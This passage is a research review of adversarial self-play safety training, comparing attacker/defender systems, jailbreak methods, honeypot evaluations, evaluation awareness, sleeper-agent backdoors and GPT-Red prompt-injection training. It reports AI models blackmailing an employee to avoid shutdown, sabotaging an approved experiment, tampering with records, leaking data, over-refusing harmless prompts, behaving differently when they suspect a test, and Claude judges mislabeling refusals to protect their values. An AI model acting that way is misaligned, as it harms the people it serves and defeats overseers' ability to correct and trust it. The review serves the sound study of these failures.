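MAGIC instructs the attacker to stay on topic, but its reward formula has no term for this. Whether a refusal counts as correct depends on the seed prompt, even if the attacker has changed its meaning. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into a harmless question, MAGIC's weights give the defender 1.5 for refusing and 0.5 for answering helpfully, so training would reward over-refusal. The attacker earns more when the defender answers. This problem follows from the formula and may be rare in practice, since MAGIC's defenders continued to answer most harmless prompts.

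### The case against zero-sum rewards

Paulus and colleagues argue that simply reversing the defender's reward makes the attacker's task too easy, because the attacker can win by getting the defender to write gibberish. The scores below are invented, but the defender's scores follow the judge's instructions, which put unreadable answers in the same band as answers that give the user everything they asked for.

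| Answer to a harmful seed | Defender's score | Attacker's score, zero-sum | Attacker's score, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, useful deflection | 9 | −9 | 0 |
| The harmful instructions | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the zero-sum game, the attacker gets as much reward for making the defender produce gibberish as for a successful attack, and a small model is probably easier to confuse than to persuade. The defender would then train mostly on confusing prompts and very little on persuasive ones. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender gives the kind of answer that would be right for the opposite kind of seed. Gibberish is neither a helpful answer nor a good deflection, so the attacker gets no reward for it.

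The argument is convincing for a judge that scores quality, but it applies less well to the other two systems. Their classifiers label only harm and refusal, so they would probably mark gibberish as harmless and not a refusal. If the prompt is harmless, a gibberish answer would then earn the defender the highest possible score and the attacker the lowest. The weakness is then in the defender's reward, which doesn't depend on the quality of its answers. In at least one case, this did no visible damage to general helpfulness, as measured by AlpacaEval. After self-play without private reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model won 37.7% of the test's comparisons with a stronger model, compared with 36.9% before training.

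AdvGame's ablations change one part of the system at a time, but none tests a zero-sum version, so it isn't clear how much the swapped reward contributes. MAGIC kept a zero-sum safety reward and still produced a fairly robust defender.

### Gains over training on fixed prompts

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on fixed prompts with the same reinforcement learning. Comparing against these defenders is a better test of the attacker's contribution than comparing against an untrained model, which shows only that safety training works. Both training methods included ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own answers to harmless prompts, to preserve its general abilities. The table gives attack success rates.

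| Model | WildJailbreak: before | Fixed prompts | Self-play | HarmBench: before | Fixed prompts | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 65.5% | 53.9% | 26.5% | 19.3% | 17.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% | 56.6% | 48.9% | 27.8% | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 25.9% | 21.4% | 25.9% | 13.7% | 14.4% |

Training on fixed prompts accounts for most of the improvement. Self-play adds a clear gain on WildJailbreak, whose disguised test prompts come from the same collection as the training seeds. It adds little or nothing on HarmBench, which uses ready-made attacks from 15 other methods. Self-play also gave the defender 50% more training examples, which may explain part of its lead.

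AdvGame did much better than Self-RedTeam in Paulus and colleagues' tests. On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame cut the success rate of HarmBench's ready-made attacks from 31.6% to 4.7%, while Self-RedTeam cut it to 16.8%. On WildJailbreak, AdvGame cut the rate from 69.6% to 8.5%, and Self-RedTeam cut it to 41.1%. Some of AdvGame's lead may come from longer training, because its runs could use 16 processors for 48 hours, whereas a typical Self-RedTeam run used four similar processors for two to four hours.

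Results also depend on which judge scores them. All three teams tested Qwen2.5-7B before and after Self-RedTeam training. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs, while the other two teams tested the published model.

| Judge | HarmBench, plain requests | WildJailbreak, disguised requests | "Do Anything Now" prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, Self-RedTeam's tests | 16.3% → 4.4% | 86.4% → 48.9% | 39.0% → 22.2% |
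| GPT-4o, AdvGame's tests | 11.9% → 3.8% | 69.6% → 41.1% | 36.3% → 36.3% |
| Qwen3Guard, MAGIC's tests | 25.0% → 4.7% | 70.1% → 44.2% | 32.7% → 32.3% |
| GPT-4o, MAGIC's tests | 25.6% → 19.4% | – | – |

Self-RedTeam helps against disguised requests in all the tests, but results differ on "Do Anything Now" prompts, which tell the model to play a character without rules. Liu and colleagues cite their result on these prompts as evidence that their gains don't depend on the judge used in training, but neither of the other teams found any real improvement. Liu and colleagues have stronger evidence from a defender that they trained with Qwen3Guard and tested with WildGuard. It beat the defender trained with WildGuard on 8 of 11 safety measures.

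MAGIC's own results depend even more on the judge. On HarmBench's plain requests, MAGIC cut the attack success rate from 25.0% to 1.9% when judged by Qwen3Guard, which had also supplied the training reward, but only from 25.6% to 13.4% when judged by GPT-4o. The defender may have learned to give some harmful responses that Qwen3Guard fails to flag. This can't fully explain the gap, because Self-RedTeam trained with a different classifier and shows a similar gap between the same two judges. The results also depend on the judge's instructions, as the two rows for GPT-4o show.

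### How much does training the attacker add?

Paulus and colleagues removed parts of AdvGame one at a time on Qwen2.5-7B. These are the resulting attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | "Do Anything Now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Full system | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
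| No averaged weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The fixed attacker learned to produce the right format but not to attack more effectively. Using a fixed attacker nearly doubled the attack success rate on WildJailbreak but hardly changed it on HarmBench. Changing the judge or the source of the training text did far more damage. At least in this system, a developer with limited time might therefore gain more from improving the reward signal than from making the attacker more adaptive.

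The weaker judge's problems did not show in the training measures. When it scored answers one at a time, the attacker and defender both appeared to earn more reward, but the finished defender was less safe and less useful. A judge with seven billion parameters also gave higher rewards than one with 32 billion. Paulus and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to exploit the weaker judges.

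The last row of the table concerns which copy of each model generates the prompts and answers used in training. AdvGame uses a copy whose weights are a running average, so it changes more smoothly than the latest copy. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the latest copy overfits to recent changes. But averaging made defense worse when they replaced comparisons with scores and used GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, raising attack success on HarmBench from 14.9% to 33.6%. They leave open whether GRPO would do better with other rewards, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) has since combined GRPO with more detailed rewards and a staged curriculum.

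Wen and colleagues ran similar ablations, also on Qwen2.5-7B, and reached a different conclusion about the attacker. Compliance here is the share of harmless prompts that the model answers. XSTest uses plain prompts with alarming words, such as a question about killing a computer process, while WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are structured like attacks.

| Version | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Compliance, WildJailbreak | Compliance, XSTest |
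|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain harmful prompts, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
| Fine-tuned attacker, then frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Trained attacker, no fine-tuning first | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| Full system | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

Attacks succeed more often against the full system than against the other trained versions. Its advantage is that it still answers harmless prompts, so training the attacker seems to have improved the defender's ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones more than its resistance to attacks. MAGIC's frozen attacker had already learned 20 rewriting techniques, which may be why freezing it reduced safety less than freezing AdvGame's did.

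### How varied are the attacks?

Liu and colleagues compared about 250 attacks from late in training against a fixed defender with a similar number from late in self-play, using the same seeds. GPT-4o assigned each attack to one of 35 known tactics. Against the fixed defender, 86.3% of attacks used the same tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story or context. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8%.

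They also calculated an effective number of tactics, 2^H, where

H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

and p_i is the share of attacks that use tactic i. An attacker that used four tactics equally often would score 4. The fixed-defender attacker scored 1.9 and the self-play attacker 4.6.

A defender that learns to block one tactic does seem to push the attacker towards others. But five of the taxonomy's 35 tactics still made up 99% of the self-play attacks, so the defender's practice was varied but covered only a narrow part of the known range. The count also misses combinations, because GPT-4o named only the dominant tactic. Wen and colleagues report that their attacker learned to combine techniques from its fine-tuning examples, such as role play and translation.

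They also warn that variety doesn't prove effectiveness, so they tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. The attacker improved at first, but the defender adapted quickly and further gains became harder for the attacker. This could mean that the defender had become robust, or that the attacker had stopped finding new strategies. *DACE* (2026) favors the second explanation for such training in general. It describes two failures that reinforce each other, a collapse in the attacker's range of strategies and forgetting by the defender, and argues that the resulting equilibrium makes models look safer than they are.

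Researchers disagree about whether an attacker should start with examples. *CHASE* (2026) trains its attacker without attack templates or examples to imitate, on the grounds that these limit what the attacker discovers. Wen and colleagues found examples useful, but acknowledge that their attacker's exploration depends heavily on them. Another option is to train the attacker against a collection of different defenders, as Wallace and colleagues do in OpenAI's GPT-Red.

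### When the defender refuses too much

Paulus and colleagues measured compliance on harmless WildJailbreak prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 98.8% of them before training, 72.8% after Self-RedTeam and 69.9% after AdvGame. The test had about 250 prompts, so the difference between the two trained Llama models could easily be due to chance. Qwen2.5-7B's compliance fell much less, from 100% to 98.4% with Self-RedTeam and 94.4% with AdvGame.

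Liu and colleagues report much better figures for Self-RedTeam than Paulus and colleagues do. With WildGuard as the judge, Llama's compliance fell only from 98.4% to 93.6%. The two teams used different judges, but the untrained model scored almost the same with both. They also tested different checkpoints (saved copies of a trained model), because Paulus and colleagues had to train their own Llama version from the public code.

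The checkpoint seems the more likely cause of the discrepancy. Paulus and colleagues' version was also much less helpful in general, with its AlpacaEval win rate falling from 29.9% to 13.1%, whereas Liu and colleagues' version fell from 24.7% to 21.4%. Small changes to the recipe have large effects on Llama. In Liu and colleagues' tests, compliance was 85.2% without the ordinary fine-tuning, and removing private reasoning as well lowered it to 52.8%. The version without either had an attack success rate of only 2.4% on WildJailbreak, so it would look like the best defender to anyone who measured safety alone.

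Over-refusal also depends on what a harmless prompt looks like. AdvGame's Llama model became slightly more willing to answer XSTest's harmless prompts that contain alarming words, with compliance rising from 84.4% to 88.0%, but it refused far more of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts that are written like attacks. It behaves as if it had learned the proxy goal of refusing anything that resembles an attack in form. Paulus and colleagues attribute the over-refusal to the Llama attacker, which they think was too weak to write enough of the harmless prompts that draw refusals. If so, the problem is a gap in the curriculum's coverage of harmless prompts. They suggest adding ready-made prompts of this kind, which they left out to study the game by itself.

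MAGIC's results fit this explanation. The version trained only on plain harmful prompts answered almost everything on XSTest but refused half of the harmless prompts that resembled attacks, which were absent from its training. The full system's attacker was trained on 20,000 examples of harmless prompts rewritten to look suspicious. In Wen and colleagues' tests, Llama trained with the full system still answered 96.8% of such prompts, down from 99.2%. Severe over-refusal on Llama therefore doesn't seem inevitable. The attacker's refusal to write prompts can't be the whole cause, since AdvGame's Llama attacker had stopped refusing.

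### Attacks that training didn't cover

Tests with other attack methods show how far the learned resistance extends. PAIR uses a language model to revise a prompt after seeing the defender's replies, and TAP explores several revisions at once. AutoDAN produces readable prompts by combining and altering earlier ones. GCG uses access to the model's internal calculations to search for character strings that usually make no sense to a reader. X-Teaming plans a multi-turn conversation in which each question seems fairly innocent.

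| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 30.5% → 18.5% | 44.4% → 25.3% | 45.0% → 7.2% |
| TAP | – | 63.8% → 35.6% | 48.8% → 10.0% |
| AutoDAN | 55.5% → 33.6% | 47.8% → 24.4% | – |
| GCG | – | 43.9% → 11.3% | 61.6% → 25.3% |
| X-Teaming | 88.0% → 80.0% | 94.9% → 85.4% | – |

Each system's developers reported the figures in its column. Judges and attack settings differ between systems, so the figures are comparable only within a column.

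Self-RedTeam cut the success rate of PAIR attacks by 39%, but that of X-Teaming attacks by only 9%, from 88% to 80%. Self-RedTeam's training games consist of one prompt and one answer, so the defender never trains on requests that develop over a conversation, as X-Teaming's do. The X-Teaming figure is uncertain because the test used only 50 harmful behaviours, so the drop amounts to four of them. Each behaviour also had ten attack plans. If one successful plan is enough for the attack on a behaviour to count as a success, a defender can block many more plans without improving its score.

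Wen and colleagues' larger test supports the finding. They used 158 behaviours and also counted each of the 1,580 plans separately. Self-RedTeam reduced the share of successful plans only from 50.7% to 50.4%. MAGIC reduced it to 43.0%, though its attacker, like Self-RedTeam's, had trained on single prompts.

La Malfa and colleagues trained the attacker and defender on whole conversations. On requests from outside the training data, their Qwen defender reduced attack success by 68.3% on one benchmark and 52.6% on WildJailbreak. These reductions are larger than those X-Teaming showed for the other systems, but the results are only loosely comparable because their main defender tests use an untrained attacker. They also report refusals of harmless requests.

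AdvGame penalises its attacker for drifting far from its starting model, which keeps the prompts close to ordinary language. Paulus and colleagues chose this deliberately and suggest that a filter for improbable text could handle unreadable attacks. Without such a filter, AdvGame's defender did much better than Self-RedTeam's against PAIR, which writes readable prompts, but not against GCG, which produces unreadable strings. PAIR succeeded 7.2% of the time against AdvGame and 37.2% against Self-RedTeam, while GCG succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame and 23.4% against Self-RedTeam. MAGIC's lower figure for GCG comes from a search of only 50 steps, so it may reflect a weaker attack.

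The curriculum can miss even an old and public kind of attack. On Llama, AdvGame cut the success rate of HarmBench's ready-made attacks from 25.0% to 7.4%, but it cut the success rate of "Do Anything Now" prompts only from 49.3% to 42.0%. Three other defences, tested on the similar Llama 3 model, held "Do Anything Now" prompts to 1% or less, but they also answered fewer of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts (between 11% and 68%, compared with AdvGame's 69.9%). A developer could add known attacks like these to the training data without waiting for the attacker to rediscover them.

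An attacker trained alongside a defender is a particularly poor test of that defender. Wen and colleagues gave 600 harmful requests to their trained attacker and to an untrained one. Against the original Qwen2.5-7B, the trained attacker succeeded 58.0% of the time and the untrained one 37.3%. Against the MAGIC defender, the trained attacker succeeded 9.0% of the time, slightly less than the untrained one's 10.5%. PAIR, which was not used in the training, still succeeded against that defender on a quarter of HarmBench's requests.

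## Fine-tuning experiments on compliance outside the training scenarios

Defenders trained on single prompts gained little protection against long conversations, and maze agents that did well in training went to an empty corner when the cheese was moved. Language models that act as agents may likewise learn to behave well in constructed scenarios and still misbehave in situations that look different. Developers have tested this by fine-tuning a model on one kind of scenario and evaluating it on another.

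Most of this evidence bears only indirectly on adversarial curricula, because researchers or language models prepared most of the training sets in advance and didn't adapt them to the learner's mistakes. The exception is the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which searched for inputs that made the model misbehave and then trained the model on them. The fixed datasets still show how far good conduct extends beyond the training scenarios, which matters however those scenarios are chosen.

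### Training on near-copies of the test

A honeypot scenario is a constructed situation that gives a model an opportunity or temptation to misbehave. In Anthropic's best-known example, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The model can accept the shutdown or blackmail the employee.

Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations with a user and no tools. They reject two other explanations, that safety training or capability training had rewarded the bad behavior, partly because behavior kept improving during further reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning used only harmlessness tasks, so the improvement is weak evidence about capability training.

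Their first attempt to close the gap was to train on scenarios much like the tests.

1. Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it.
2. Claude played the agent in each scenario.
3. A judge removed the transcripts in which the agent took the bait, leaving about 10,000.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 trained on these by imitation.

This had surprisingly little effect. Kutasov and colleagues then changed how they produced the answers by adding an instruction to the prompt that asked for careful thought about the role of AI agents and strong opposition to deception. They deleted the instruction before training. The new answers more often explained why the agent declined the opportunity. The table shows the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

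| Data added to Claude Sonnet 4's training | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the tests, good conduct only | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with reasons for the conduct | about 29 million | about 3% |
| Near-copies, with reasons, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| "Difficult advice" | 3 million | about 1% |

A partial repeat with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset gave similar results, so differences in size don't explain the benefit of giving reasons.

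An adversarial generator would have searched for scenarios in which Claude misbehaved, whereas the judge's filter discarded those transcripts. The fall from 22% to 15% may therefore understate how much training on near-copies can reduce misbehaviour when a generator selects them for difficulty. A result in the paper's appendix weakly supports this. A prompt that told the model to stop at nothing made misbehaviour more likely, and placing that prompt before good answers in the training data reduced misbehaviour more than training on good answers without it.

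### Advice about someone else's dilemma

The last row of the table is the best evidence of transfer. In the "difficult advice" data, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences do more without human approval. The model has no tools and nothing to gain. Training on these conversations improved the model's conduct as an agent as much as training on near-copies of the test scenarios did, with 1/28 of the tokens.

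The model trained on advice also generalised better. It had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a broader range of misconduct, ahead of models trained on either size of honeypot set. Production models show a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero after it trained on synthetic honeypots, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. These two models also differ in other ways, so the experimental models are better evidence.

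Most of the benefit came from the answers. In the final step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%. Leaving out a similar step that improved the prompts raised it only to 2%, which was within the margin of error. An adversarial generator controls the prompts, so this result suggests that its contribution is limited when the answers or the judge are poor. Similarly, in AdvGame's experiments, weakening the judge did more damage than freezing the attacker.

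The advice data was less independent of the tests than it looks. The program that produced it started from a summary of the worrying behaviour, a model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. Kutasov and colleagues also compared many datasets on the honeypots, so the honeypots influenced which dataset they preferred, even though none appeared in that dataset. The broader assessment partly protects against this.

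A separate reinforcement learning experiment kept the harmful user requests the same but added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. Although the model never needed the tools, its honeypot scores improved slightly faster than with the plain chat versions. A generator that rewrites only the user's message, as the attackers in the previous section did, would not produce this variety.

### Documents instead of demonstrations

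Developers can also try to shape a model's behaviour before it learns to hold conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on generated documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set that emphasised stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In runs with a smaller model, the models trained on constitutional documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

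OpenAI had much less success with a similar idea. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested midtraining, an extra stage between pretraining on general text and later training on tasks. One model, about the size of o4-mini, was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well. A second was trained on the same number about AIs choosing badly, and a third skipped the stage. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training.

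On multiple-choice questions closely related to the training documents, the models ranked in the expected order. On most chat tests, the models trained on documents about good and bad AIs scored about the same. On agent tests, which included tests for secret rule-breaking and cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

The amount of text probably doesn't explain the disagreement, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic's large document sets were of similar size. OpenAI's documents all described similar choices between a good and a bad action, while Anthropic's were more varied and discussed principles at length. The later training also differed. The two companies' results agree on blackmail, one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good-AI documents led to better behavior than its bad-AI ones. Improvement on blackmail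 is therefore poor evidence of better conduct in general.

### Could the model tell that it was a test?

A model may behave well in a honeypot because it has recognised a test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it could also explain the good scores above. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two versions of it. A model may have overfitted to features that tests have in common, or it may use those features to pursue different objectives in tests and in real use. Both produce the same behaviour in the test. Training on near-copies could easily produce the first, because a model that learns the proxy goal "behave well in contrived dilemmas" would earn full marks on all of them.

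Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on such near-copies, and outputs from both often stated that the model was in a test. Anthropic chose not to report full honeypot results for Haiku 4.5 because of these statements, according to a system card passage quoted by the blogger Simon Willison.

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test is an easy but weak check. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models. In each, a simple calculation on the model's internal activations could distinguish test prompts from ordinary user prompts better than chance. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of suspicion, and the internal measure hardly predicted which ones did. The measure may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and real chats,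 but a model's failure to mention a test still isn't good evidence that it hasn't noticed one.

Models do not always act differently when they voice suspicion that they are being tested. In the robot-control tests of *SayDo* (2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the others. In one episode, it reasoned that refusing might be the correct behaviour in a test, then carried out the instruction anyway.

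Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes a more direct check, which changes the model's internal activations.

1. Researchers record the activations for a sentence stating that the AI is undergoing testing, and for one stating that it is having a conversation.
2. They subtract one set from the other to get a direction associated with testing.
3. They push the activations away from that direction while the model works through a honeypot.
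4. They repeat the test with random directions, in case any disturbance of this size causes misbehaviour.

Anthropic tried 14 directions, some of which it found by other methods.

| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Misbehaviour, unchanged | Highest misbehaviour with awareness suppressed | Misbehaviour, older Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
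| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Ten random directions produced no misbehaviour on the synthetic honeypots. Awareness could therefore explain much of Sonnet 4.5's improvement on the honeypots, but only a small part of its improvement on research sabotage. The 8–9% figure comes from the most effective direction, and most others gave 5% or less. Suppressing a direction may also disturb the model's ethical reasoning, which would make awareness look more important than it is.

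Anthropic removed the honeypot-like scenarios from Claude Opus 4.5's training because it suspected that they increased awareness of being tested. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version with reasoning switched on and found mentions of being tested in 17.1% of runs, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. By the end of training, however, the rate had risen to about Sonnet 4.5's level. Suppressing this awareness in Opus 4.5 increased misbehaviour only slightly and only on some tests, so its good conduct seems to depend less on recognising a test.

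Anthropic suspects that the rate rose because training encouraged the model to think about the motives behind a prompt. If the advice data was part of that training, it may have taught both ethical reasoning and suspicion. The experimental models in *Teaching Claude Why* finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so they couldn't have read about it there, but they could still have noticed that it was contrived.

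Models had difficulty telling the institute's simulated coding sessions from real ones when the tasks were harmless, and neither Claude model sabotaged research in the simulations. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable even in realistic tests, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes work that developers probably don't yet give to models.

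### New scenarios in summer 2026

Anthropic applied the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, and Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the original honeypots. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested Opus 4.5 and later models in new situations. They thought up scenarios, ran them with an auditing agent that played the other characters, read the transcripts and revised the scenarios. The test scenarios, unlike the training data, came from a human-directed adaptive search for failures.

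In one scenario, an agent at an AI laboratory objects to an experiment that its team has approved. In another, the founder of a failing company asks an agent to help hide a payment to himself. In a third, an agent finds that its employer has published a misleading safety result. The table shows the number of failures in 20 runs per model.

| Model | Interfered with the experiment openly | Interfered secretly | Tampered with company records | Leaked confidential information |
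|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 | 6 | 1 |

A perfect score on blackmail didn't mean that a model would stay within its authority elsewhere. The Claude models disclosed their interference with the experiment, but so did GPT-5.5, so Anthropic's training may not be the reason. There is also no version of Opus 4.5 without the new training to compare it with. The rates are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because Lynch and colleagues adjusted each scenario against only some of them. A low rate may mean that nobody found the version of the scenario that would have made that model misbehave.

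The fourth scenario matters most for adversarial curricula because it tests models as judges. Lynch and colleagues gave models transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct label was always "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When it was told instead that "compliant" would be the penalised label, its error rate on the same transcripts fell to 3.3%. Other recent Claude models behaved similarly.

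A stricter definition of compliance cut Claude judges' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%, though many of them declined to give a label. Models from other developers made far fewer errors, but the transcripts all showed a Claude model defending values that Claude judges are likely to share. A judge that makes these errors would corrupt the reward in the cases where the developer wants to change a model's values, and the generator would then get credit for the wrong failures.

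Lynch and colleagues chose their main examples from transcripts in which the model didn't mention a test. They acknowledge that this is far from enough to rule out that the model was aware of being tested, and cite newer work in which suppressing this awareness raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%. Models can also misbehave when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected one in 12 of its 20 runs of the laboratory scenario and secretly sabotaged the experiment in 7 of those 12, compared with 4 of the other 8.

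### Good conduct that depends on the prompt

Corrective training can also leave bad behaviour in place for particular kinds of prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried to repair a model with emergent misalignment, a known problem in which training a model to write insecure code also makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They trained the model on fixed datasets of ordinary, helpful conversations.

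After 10,000 of these conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no harmful answers to eight standard questions, such as how to make money quickly. Harmful answers became about ten times as common when the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the prompts resemble the original insecure-code data.

The remaining problem was small. With the code-like prompt, 0.41% of answers were harmful, or about ten out of 2,400 (eight questions, each answered 100 times in each of three training runs). Two of the questions accounted for most of them. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no harmful answers, and a second set of benign data produced consistent results. The effect is therefore probably real, but it matters mainly for a model that answers millions of prompts.

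Mixing good and bad data from the start hid much more of the harmful behavior. When insecure code made up 20% of the training set, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions but to 22.3% of the code-like versions. GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers to 31.2% of the code-like versions. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

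These models had learned when to misbehave as well as how. An adversarial curriculum could leave similar context-dependent misbehavior in a model if an early judge rewarded bad answers in one context and the generator later found failures only in others. To detect it, developers would have to test prompts that resemble the faulty training data.

Reinforcement learning usually trains a model on its own answers, which may make harmful behavior less likely to spread to unrelated questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers under a prompt that requested them, using either its own answers or another model's. When they used the same prompt with unrelated questions, the version trained on its own answers gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% for the version trained on another model's answers. The benefit didn't appear consistently in other models.

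### What adversarial training did to sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* studied models deliberately given a backdoor, so that a trigger in the prompt makes them misbehave. In the version that later researchers copied, the model repeats a hostile sentence if a tag at the start of the prompt indicates deployment, and otherwise answers normally. Training the models to imitate good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove this behaviour. Adversarial training could also make the models better at recognising the true trigger, and so better at appearing safe.

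A coverage gap would explain that result. If the generator finds prompts that accidentally set off the bad behaviour but never finds the trigger itself, each correction trains the model to distinguish those prompts from the trigger. The model then misbehaves more selectively, and the generator stops finding failures.

Later work has made the 2024 results look less general. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the set-up with five Llama models. Training on ordinary good answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model. Training the models to talk like pirates completely or mostly stopped it in four, probably because the new style spread to prompts containing the trigger. The original study had found backdoors more persistent in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers, even after the researchers removed that reasoning from the answers. The replication found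 them less persistent with its own version of that method. Its results also depended on the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the model's weights.

But the pirate training seems only to have suppressed the backdoor, which came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again. In some other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in corrective training and returned as that training continued. The replication didn't include adversarial training, so it doesn't test the finding about triggers. It does show that a fall in failures during training, or even at the end, doesn't prove the behaviour has gone.

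## Developers' reports on adversarial training of deployed models

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of adversarial training for deployed models. It trained an attacker, GPT-Red, by self-play and used GPT-Red's prompts in training its GPT models. Those models resist prompt injection far better than their predecessors, even on some kinds of attack that OpenAI kept out of training. The cause of the improvement is less certain, because OpenAI's reports don't compare any production model with a version trained without the attacks.

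### How GPT-Red earns its reward

GPT-Red trains mainly on prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues study both indirect injection, which uses planted instructions, and direct injection, in which a user's message tries to override instructions from someone with more authority, such as an app's developer. A round of training on indirect injection has seven steps.

1. The training program picks an ordinary task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of several defender models.
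2. It picks a place for the attack, usually the output of one tool, and a goal, such as leaking simulated private data.
3. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, revises it and submits a final version.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns 0.
5. The program inserts the attack, and the defender carries on with its task from that point.
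6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the original task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The validity rules limit GPT-Red to what a real attacker could plausibly control. It can rewrite one tool response or a few unimportant files, but it can't change the tool itself or the file that holds the user's standing instructions. The rules may also limit an attack's length or require it to match the tool's usual format. If GPT-Red replaces an image, the new image must keep the facts the defender needs to answer the user.

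These rules serve part of the purpose that regret serves in a maze, because they normally ensure that the defender can ignore the planted text and finish the job. Wallace and colleagues read examples and judged the checks highly effective, but they give no error rate.

For requests that break OpenAI's content rules, a judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to a maximally harmful one. Two extra filters stop GPT-Red from inflating this score. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and require only a superficial change to it, such as a translation. The other rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user.

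In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often converged on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different weaknesses. To test whether this worked, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many of these attacks failed, which suggests that the attacker had learned to target each model's weaknesses.

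### From the attacker to the production model

The defenders in this game were earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5, and GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights. Training GPT-Red used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. After that training, OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for training GPT-5.6 and mixed them with ordinary tasks.

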